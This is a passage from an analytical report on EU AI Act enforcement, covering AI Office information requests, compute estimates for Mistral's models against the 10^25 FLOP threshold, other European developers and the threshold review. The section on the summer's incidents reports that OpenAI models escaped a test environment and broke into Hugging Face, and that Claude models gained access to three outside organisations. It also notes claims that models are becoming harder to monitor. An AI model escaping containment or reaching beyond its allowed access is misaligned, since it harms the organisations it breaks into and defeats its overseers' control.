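Refusing to sign the Code leaves Meta's legal duties unchanged, but the company may face closer scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration objected to this, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The complaint has some merit, because the prospect of smaller fines puts pressure on companies to sign a voluntary document. But Meta declined and stayed on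 the European market, and NVIDIA never signed.

It is harder to tell why Chinese firms have not signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba may gain little from signing, since a developer below the threshold has no use for the safety chapter and one with a qualifying open-source licence has fewer documentation duties to demonstrate. This is a weaker explanation for not signing the copyright chapter, because an open licence does not remove the copyright duties.

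### The information requests of August 2026

Before August 2026 the AI Office depended on companies to cooperate. In March an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The first formal requests followed on 24 August. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or carry systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

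A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The figure of more than 30 is therefore not a count of firms with systemic-risk models, and she did not say how many developers received the safety questions.

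Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. A small company with a model barely above 10^23 FLOP could receive one for missing paperwork. The safety questions concerned:

- protection of the model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI could steal it;
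- the access that developers give outside evaluators;
- what developers do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These match the duties in Article 55, so the Commission probably regards a company that received them as a provider of a systemic-risk model. It may also regard a company that got no letter as one. Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them in previous months, so a leading developer that got no letter may have been cooperating well.

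The Commission did not name the companies that received its requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had heard from the Commission, and none replied immediately. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports only that the companies were in various parts of the world and that the requests could lead to formal investigations. Some recipients were in Asia, so enforcement reaches beyond American and European firms, but this does not establish that a Chinese company received the safety questions.

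Press reports that name firms need similar caution. In 2025, Foo's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* mentioned Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of systemic-risk and "foundation" models. That sentence covers both levels of duties, so it does not establish that the Commission had classified any of the five.

A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, after which the Commission may fine it for failing to answer.

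### OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during security tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, a Commission official said both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

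On 9 October, a dpa-AFX report, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), said that the Commission had demanded information from both firms. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November account of the Commission requesting additional details. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The November account may describe a second round of questions or the October letters in more detail. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the breaches to October.

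By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. So neither company was yet under formal investigation, and neither had been found to have broken the law.

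Whether the Act applies to the incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The companies could rely on the Act's exclusion for research before release.

The Commission has a reasonable answer, because Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development and its duties can begin during training. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's argument would be stronger for a model that was already on sale. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was selling Sol in the EU at the time, it could hardly claim that the model existed only for research, though it could still say that the test was research.

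The outcome also matters for other firms above the threshold. If the exclusion covered everything that happens before release, the duty to secure a model during training would require little. Borak mentions hacking incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the October requests reported so far went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The staff behind the enforcement

Reports on the AI Office's staffing differ mainly because they count different groups. Virkkunen told the European Parliament before enforcement began that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's figure of 36 is for the unit that evaluates models. McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Brussels responds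 to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

The office could have close to 80 people working on the safety of advanced models if all 38 were new and assigned to that work, or about 40 if the figure describes the existing unit. Even 40 is workable for a dozen developers, but the same office also has to deal with more than 30 companies over copyright and with every other provider above 10^23 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that threshold.

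Checking the companies' compute figures would require further expertise. Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including on compute. An error in the declared compute is unlikely to change the classification of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Verification would matter most for a company close to the threshold, such as a Chinese developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a new open-weight model.

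## European developers measured against the threshold

Mistral is the only EU developer with a realistic chance of bearing the systemic-risk obligations today. Its two large models from 2024 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but Mistral has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Whether it already bears the obligations depends on two models from 2026, Medium 3.5 and Large 4, whose compute outsiders have to estimate.

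The table applies the short formula, six operations per active parameter per token, to Mistral's four main candidates. The token counts in the first column are assumptions that cover the range other large developers have disclosed.

| Training tokens | Large 2 (123 billion active) | Medium 3.5 (128 billion active) | Large 3 (41 billion active) | Large 4 (49 billion active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
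| 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 20 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| 30 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| 36 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | 14 trillion | 13 trillion | 41 trillion | 34 trillion |

Large 2 and Medium 3.5 are dense models and reach the threshold with fairly ordinary amounts of training data. Large 3 and Large 4 have far more total parameters, but they are mixture-of-experts models and need much more data to reach it.

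### Mistral Large and Large 2

The only two European models on Epoch AI's list of 33 are Mistral Large (February 2024), at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch labels both estimates "low-precision".

Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute from the known cost of training. Dividing that cost by the prices of Scaleway, a cloud company that rents out chips, gives chip-hours, which can be converted into operations. The estimate is only 10% above the threshold, so a small error in the price or the assumed utilisation could put the model below it.

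The estimate for Mistral Large 2 builds on the one for Mistral Large, so an error in the first could carry over into the second. It also draws on details of the training cluster and the model's benchmark scores. The benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and dividing the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2.2 gives 9.5 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold.

By a rough calculation from the number of parameters, Mistral would have had to train Large 2 on about 28 trillion tokens to reach Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in the same month. With that much data, Large 2 would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate may well be too high, but Large 2 would still be above the threshold unless Mistral used fewer than 14 trillion tokens.

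Mistral released Large 2 on 24 July 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)*. The model duties began to apply more than a year later, so the 2027 deadline covers Large 2.

Mistral would also have a good argument for an exception by 2027. Mistral Large 2 ranked fourth of 68 models on Epoch AI's capability index at release and now ranks 176th of 247, so it would look much weaker than the most advanced models at the time of notification.

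### How Mistral classifies its later models

Mistral publishes a governance page for each family of models, listing the release date and legal classification of every version. In mid-2026 it classed all its Medium 3 and Large 3 models as "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. This label does not strictly rule out systemic-risk status, since systemic-risk models are also general-purpose models. But a company that had notified the Commission about a model would have little reason to omit that status.

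Outsiders can't check the label against a published compute total. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Mistral no points for disclosing the compute, time, hardware or amount of data used to train Medium 3. It quotes Mistral's general policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The AI Office can request this information, so it may know the total.

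### Medium 3.5

Medium 3.5 is the model for which Mistral's classification is hardest to accept without more evidence. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes it as a dense model with 128 billion parameters and gives the size of its training data as "Undisclosed". It reaches the threshold at:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.28 × 10^11) = 1.3 × 10^13, or 13 trillion tokens

That is not much data for a leading model released in April 2026. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B, all at least nine months older, were each trained on between 14.8 and 15.6 trillion tokens. GLM-5, which came out two months before Medium 3.5, was trained on 28.5 trillion. Training Medium 3.5 on that much data would have taken 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

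Mistral may have trained on less data. Each token requires about three times as much compute in Medium 3.5 as in Large 3, because three times as many parameters are active, so a company with limited chips might train on fewer tokens. At 10 trillion tokens, the model would come to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the classification would be right if reinforcement learning and private synthetic data together added less than 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The classification is therefore possible, but only if Mistral was more sparing with data than any of the developers just mentioned.

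A model's architecture greatly affects how many training tokens it would need to reach the threshold. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists 119 billion total parameters for Mistral's Small 4, almost as many as Medium 3.5 has, but only 6.5 billion active ones. Small 4 would therefore need about 256 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it can be classified as below the threshold without knowing how much data it was trained on.

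Medium 3.5 may also have a later deadline. Mistral lists it as a "Model Version" in the Medium 3.0 family, whose base model was released on 7 May 2025. On the Large 3 page, Mistral uses the same label for the instruction-tuned version of a base model. If the label means the same thing here, Medium 3.5 was built on a pre-training run from before August 2025, and on the Commission's reading it would count as the same model as its base, with a 2027 deadline. All the compute since that run would then count towards a single total, making the total more likely to exceed 10^25.

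If Mistral pre-trained Medium 3.5 from scratch, there is no grace period, and total training compute above the threshold would have brought the added duties immediately. Mistral did train the model's vision encoder, the part that processes images, from scratch, but that doesn't show whether the language model was also new.

NVIDIA also calls Medium 3.5 a "merged" model. This seems to mean that one set of weights now handles instructions, reasoning and coding, which Mistral previously divided among several products. If Mistral literally merged the weights of separately trained models, the compute used to train each one would also count toward the threshold.

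### Large 3

The plain classification is much more convincing for Large 3. With 41 billion active parameters, the model would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 41 trillion tokens, more than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3. The number of tokens needed may be slightly higher. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* divides the active parameters into 39 billion for language and 2.5 billion for the vision encoder. Text does not pass through the vision encoder, so a model trained only on text would need 43 trillion tokens.

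The hardware points the same way. Mistral AI trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation:

3,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that speed the chips would take a little over 97 days to reach the threshold. Mistral has not disclosed how long training took, and a run of more than three months is possible, so we cannot conclude from the hardware alone that the model stayed below the threshold.

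Training with 8-bit numbers would double the chips' peak speed and, at the same utilisation, cut the time to 49 days, but developers rarely get the full benefit. When DeepSeek trained V3, each chip achieved 340 trillion operations per second, about 17% of its 8-bit peak. At that speed, Mistral's chips would have needed about 113 days.

Large 3 is probably below the threshold. To exceed it, the model would have needed both a long training run and more data than Alibaba used for Qwen3. With Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, Large 3's pre-training would take 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving about 1.1 × 10^24 for later training before it reached 10^25.

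### Large 4: an estimate from the hardware

Large 4 is a different case because Mistral trained it on a much more powerful cluster. The company says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports a training time of "roughly two months" and 4,000 chips, apparently rounding Mistral's figure.

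The calculation below is an estimate, not a disclosed total. It assumes 60 days of training and a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip. Together the 3,800 chips ran for:

3,800 × 60 × 86,400 = 1.97 × 10^10 chip-seconds

At 40% utilisation, this gives:

(1.97 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.40 = 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

That is twice the threshold. At peak speed for the whole period, the cluster would have performed 4.9 × 10^25 operations, so Large 4 exceeds 10^25 if utilisation averaged more than about 20%.

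| Average utilisation, 16-bit peak | Estimated compute for Large 4 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| 20% | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, gives 30% to 50% as the typical hardware utilization for large training runs. Any value in that range puts Large 4 above the threshold. Erben and colleagues give a wider range for language models, starting at 20%, which would put Large 4 almost exactly at the threshold.

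The other inputs matter less. Using 4,000 chips instead of 3,800 raises the estimate by 5%. If "roughly two months" meant 45 days, 40% utilisation would give 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the break-even utilisation would rise to 27%. If it meant 75 days, the break-even would fall to 16%. At 40% utilisation, the cluster passes 10^25 FLOP after about 30 days, so an error in the duration alone would change the result only if the run lasted less than about half the assumed time.

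Low utilisation deserves consideration, though. Maier reports that Large 4 sends each token through four of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Chips training a model of this kind have to exchange a lot of data, and faster chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for it. The two months also include time lost to equipment failures and restarts.

### Checking the estimate against the data

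With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 reaches the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. Maier counts 52 billion when including the embedding and output layers (the parts that convert text into numbers and back). On that count, the model reaches the threshold at 32 trillion tokens.

The hardware estimate looks high given the number of tokens it implies. If Large 4 took 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and all of it was ordinary training, Mistral must have used about 67 trillion tokens, almost twice as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. That would be an unusually large amount, though it is possible, since developers can repeat data and generate more of it, and Mistral drew on text in more than 160 languages.

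If Mistral instead used 28.5 trillion tokens, as Z.ai did for GLM-5, pre-training would have taken 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The cluster's average utilisation over the 60 days would then have been 17%. The geometric mean of 8.4 × 10^24 and the hardware estimate is 1.3 × 10^25, but this figure is no more reliable than the token count, which is a guess based on another company's model.

Training after pre-training narrows the gap between the methods, because it uses chip time without adding to the pre-training data. If it made up 20% of total compute, as it did for DeepSeek's R1, Large 4 would reach the threshold with only 27 trillion tokens of pre-training data. GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 were all pre-trained on more than that.

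### 8-bit arithmetic

The estimate assumes 16-bit numbers. A Blackwell chip's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, to about 5 × 10^15 operations per second. If Mistral trained in that format and still achieved 40% of the peak, the total would be 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the break-even would fall to 10%.

Assuming 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak is optimistic. At DeepSeek's 17%, the estimate would be about 1.7 × 10^25, slightly less than the 16-bit estimate at 40%. The number format therefore does not change the central estimate much, but makes it harder to argue that Large 4 stayed below the threshold. Developers switch to 8-bit training to get more operations out of the same chips, and all those operations count towards the threshold. Epoch AI's database makes no adjustment for the format either.

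### Three more weeks of reinforcement learning

Mistral continued training the model after launching the preview on 6 October. It attributes the gains in the released version to "three weeks of additional reinforcement learning", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, also reports three weeks of extra training. The compute used in this training counts towards the same model's total.

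If all 3,800 chips worked on it for 21 days, their full capacity would have been 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation is usually low while a model generates its own answers, so the actual amount was probably much smaller:

| Use of the cluster during the three weeks | Added compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Half the chips at 10% utilisation | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| All chips at 10% | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| All chips at 20% | 3.4 × 10^24 |
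| All chips at 40% | 6.9 × 10^24 |

Mistral served the public preview from the same infrastructure, so it may not have had every chip available for training, but the extra weeks could still push a model that was slightly below the threshold at launch over it. With another 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, Large 4 would pass 10^25 if utilisation during the first two months averaged just 17%. It would then have entered the systemic-risk class after it was on the market.

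Mistral AI is likely to train Large 4 further, since it described its gains from reinforcement learning as showing "no signs of saturation" and plans to use the model as the foundation for a generation of specialised models. Even if Large 4 is below the threshold today, Mistral has to keep counting the compute used to train it.

The evidence suggests that Large 4 took between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is more likely above the threshold than below it. The hardware supports the upper end of that range, and the token count supports the lower end. Disclosing either the token count or the average utilisation would probably settle the matter.

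### Whether Mistral has notified the Commission

No notification for Large 4 appears to be public as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that Mistral didn't file one, because the Commission has apparently not published its list of systemic-risk models. Mistral's governance site, where it classifies its other models, is the first place to look for a classification of Large 4.

To allow two months of training before the launch on 6 October, the run must have begun by early August 2026. Mistral had to estimate the total compute before starting, so if it expected to exceed the threshold, its notification was due by about mid-August, shortly after enforcement began.

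Mistral's testing before the release would fit a model classified as systemic-risk or one that is not. While the weights were private, Mistral had cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Article 55 requires this kind of adversarial testing for systemic-risk models. But a company that sells a model for cybersecurity work also has commercial reasons to do it, and Mistral has signed the whole Code of Practice.

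Mistral's Large 4 came out in October 2026, so it has no grace period. If it is above the threshold, Mistral already has the safety duties, unless the Commission has granted an exception.

### Could Mistral argue that Large 4 is an exception?

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a provider can either submit evidence that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or show that the model presents no systemic risk despite having them.

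Mistral has decent evidence for the first argument. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed the preview behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Maier puts the released version tenth of 23 models on the same firm's general index, and the leading closed models are further ahead. The compute would also help Mistral, because a model at one to two times the threshold is not far above it.

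The people who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter read the law similarly. In a statement at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk obligations, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A mid-field model fits that description poorly, although Mistral could still be one of the 15.

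This argument is weakest on cybersecurity. The Commission lists offensive cyber operations among the systemic risks, and Mistral advertises Large 4 as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity. The company reports that Large 4 ranked in the top five on Artificial Analysis's cyber index at launch. On one of the index's tests, in which a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then fix it, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model.

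Mistral could reply that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the test because they refused the task, so the result does not show that Large 4 is more skilled. But this reply would not help much with the Commission. Even if Large 4 is less capable than its strongest competitors, it may present more risk because it carries out a task they refuse and anyone can now download it. Mistral would also have to convince the Commission that Large 4 lags behind the frontier while telling customers that it is at the frontier in a field the Commission considers dangerous.

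### Aleph Alpha and the publicly funded models

Epoch AI found no other European developer above the threshold. It exhaustively reviewed releases from companies known to have large clusters and looked only briefly at most others. It also searched the main leaderboards for models that performed as well as the weakest models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. A very large European language model would probably have appeared in that search. The search covers models only up to mid-2025, so newer ones need their own calculation.

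The German company Aleph Alpha released one in October 2026. Its Kolibri is a German and English model with 78.1 billion parameters, of which 3.46 billion are active for each token. According to Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026), Aleph Alpha pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens with 768 of NVIDIA's B200 chips:

6 × (3.46 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

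Kolibri's training compute is 4% of the threshold, and the model would have to be trained on about 480 trillion tokens to reach it. Training after the main run would raise the total, but not nearly enough to reach the threshold. Even mistakenly counting all 78.1 billion parameters would give 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold of 10^25. Kolibri exceeds the lower threshold of 10^23, so Aleph Alpha has the basic duties of a general-purpose model provider. Because Kolibri has an Apache 2.0 licence, an exemption reduces those duties if the other conditions are met.

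EuroLLM is an EU-funded project by universities and companies to build models for all official EU languages. Its developers trained the 9-billion-parameter version on about 4 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a little over twice the lower threshold and about 2% of the upper one.

Apertus comes much closer to the threshold. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

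| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2% |
| Kolibri | 3.46 billion | 20 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |

By these figures, a Swiss public project has used about 15 times as much compute as Aleph Alpha and roughly twice as much as DeepSeek used for V3. A successor model of the same size would cross the threshold if it were trained on 24 trillion tokens, and public funding would not exempt it from the systemic-risk obligations.

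OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and supercomputing centres that began work in 2025, is harder to place without the size and token count of a finished flagship model. Its starting budget of about €37 million gives some idea of what it could train. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, a single successful run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about €14 million, more than a third of that budget, though public supercomputers could supply the chip time outside that budget.

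### Black Forest Labs and image models

Black Forest Labs, a German company, makes the FLUX image models. The short formula is hard to apply to image generators, which process pictures in repeated steps instead of predicting one token at a time, so comparison with similar models is more useful.

Epoch AI found no image model from any company trained with more than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its reference point was Stable Diffusion 3, whose developer reported using less than 10^23 FLOP, under one-hundredth of the threshold. Epoch AI also noted that some image models near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025 came from developers that probably lacked the resources for a 10^25 FLOP training run.

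It is unclear whether any Black Forest Labs model exceeds 10^23 FLOP and counts as general-purpose at all. The company signed the Code of Practice in full, which suggests it expects some of its models to qualify, although a firm can sign without having such a model.

Video models take much more compute to train than image models. Meta reported using slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train its video generator, Movie Gen, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 exceeded the threshold. A European image company that built a large video model could move from far below the threshold to near it in one generation.

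### Which firms count as European

The AI Act classifies providers by whether they are established in the Union, not by nationality. Mistral is an EU firm by that test, since its *Legal Notice* identifies it as a French company with its registered office in Paris.

Apertus is European, but Switzerland is outside the EU, so its Swiss developers are in the same legal position as an American or Korean university. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, so some of the work behind Gemini is geographically European. But the United Kingdom is also outside the EU, and an American company owns the laboratory and sells the models.

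Franzen names the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as an investor in Mistral. Having an American shareholder does not make Mistral a foreign provider under the Act. Such a shareholder could influence the company's decisions, but only with enough votes or contractual rights.

Another possible test of whether a developer is European is where it does the work. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centres in Europe and offers a European deployment that it operates itself. Kumar (2026) reports in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* that Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri from scratch in Germany and Finland. Both companies used American chips, but excluding developers that buy from NVIDIA would leave hardly any European ones, so hardware is better treated as a dependency than as a sign of nationality.

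A company's place of registration is also a poor guide to where its model came from. A French firm that fine-tunes Qwen or Llama is a European company with a Chinese or American base model. Mistral and Aleph Alpha are in a stronger position because they train their models from scratch.

For the obligations, the most useful way to classify a firm is by where the legal entity that releases the model is established and who controls that entity. A firm is European if it is both established in Europe and controlled from there, and mixed if only one of these is true. A developer established in Europe would be mixed if a non-European parent company decided which models it trains, even if all its engineers worked in Munich. Scattered non-European investors would not make it mixed if its management were European.

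Mistral is the only firm above the threshold whether "European" means the EU alone or the EU plus Switzerland. Excluding every company with American investors would remove Mistral and leave none.

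## Who would be covered if the threshold moved

If the European Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, Mistral would almost certainly leave the systemic-risk class, and so would ByteDance, Z.ai and Huawei. On the public estimates, every remaining company would be American. The Commission has been reviewing the threshold since 2025 but does not appear to have changed it as of early December 2026.

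### How the Commission can change it

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. The reasons it lists include better algorithms, which could justify lowering the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which could justify raising it.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. A threshold adopted in mid-January 2027 could therefore apply from mid-April at the earliest.

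The delegated power covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators. It probably doesn't extend to a test based on company size, which would need an ordinary amendment of the Act.

### Where the review stands

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it.

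France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question out of its wider simplification of digital rules. The 2026 omnibus left Article 51 unchanged.

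In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed the threshold review among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026) that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

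There has been little public sign of progress since. Uuk's summary of the 18 November 2026 meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states, doesn't mention the threshold. The board's next meeting should be in early March 2027. The European Commission's fact page still describes the threshold as under review, but the page seems to date from about August 2025. Given the three-month objection period, a change before spring 2027 is very unlikely.

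### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, from March 2024, estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, then added 50% for bugs and failures. The cost was about $10 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $104 million at 10^26. Probably very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, and Clark guessed that Mistral was among them.

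At DeepSeek's 17% utilisation the cost would more than double, though a well-funded start-up could still pay it.

Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when drafting the law. This was right for models. The Commission had one or two in mind in 2024, and Epoch AI's list has 33 up to mid-2025. It is less clear for companies, because those 33 models came from twelve developers, and the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had assumed 5 to 15 providers.

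Epoch AI published a forecast of model counts in May 2025. It first projected the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributed compute across the other models according to the pattern since 2010, adjusted for how many developers stay close to the leader, and counted the models above each threshold. In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year and the number of notable models grows by 18% a year.

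| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest chip cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

These counts cover only notable models, so they leave out many less prominent ones.

At 4.6 times a year, the compute used in the largest training run grows tenfold in about 18 months. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore offset only that much growth. If the median forecast is right, about as many models will exceed 10^26 at the start of 2027 as exceeded 10^25 in mid-2025.

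The forecast is hard to check because no complete count for late 2026 appears to be public. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that Epoch's count of models above 10^25 had passed 30 by May 2026 and calls this more than a doubling. But Epoch's list already had 33 models from before mid-2025, so that number isn't evidence of growth since then.

### Raising the threshold to 10^26

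Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They argued that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator can thoroughly evaluate only a limited number. They thought a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also wanted the threshold reviewed twice a year, taking into account the number of models covered, recent capability gains and efficiency improvements.

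*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed the same number. It called the 10^25 threshold too blunt and proposed making the change before the Act's obligations for general-purpose models began that August.

On Epoch AI's list, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch's range for it starts at 5 × 10^25. The highest estimate for an OpenAI model is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, and Google's newest models on the list have no estimate. Both companies have released several generations since and very probably have models above 10^26 by now.

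On these figures, NVIDIA and Inflection would no longer be covered. Nor would Meta, whose largest listed model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was at 5.2 × 10^25 and still in training when Epoch made its estimate. The highest Chinese figure is 3.6 × 10^25, for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus. Z.ai's later GLM-5, which Europeans can download, would have needed about 15 times the compute it used to reach 10^26. Large 4, at an estimated 10^25 to 2 × 10^25, is also far below 10^26.

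One argument for 10^26 is that it would restore the threshold's original position relative to the largest model, but this holds only if the largest model is still about the size of Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. When legislators reached agreement in December 2023, 10^25 was a fifth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then the largest model on its list. A fifth of Grok-3's compute is 9.2 × 10^25, close to the proposed threshold. If the largest training run has kept growing 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, it is now around 7 × 10^27, and a fifth of that is about 1.4 × 10^27.

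The main drawback of a higher threshold is that the Commission would have to find dangerous models below it. Erben and colleagues note that the threshold needn't be perfect, since the Commission can still designate a model. But designation puts the work on the AI Office's small evaluation unit instead of on the provider.

### Tying it to the largest model

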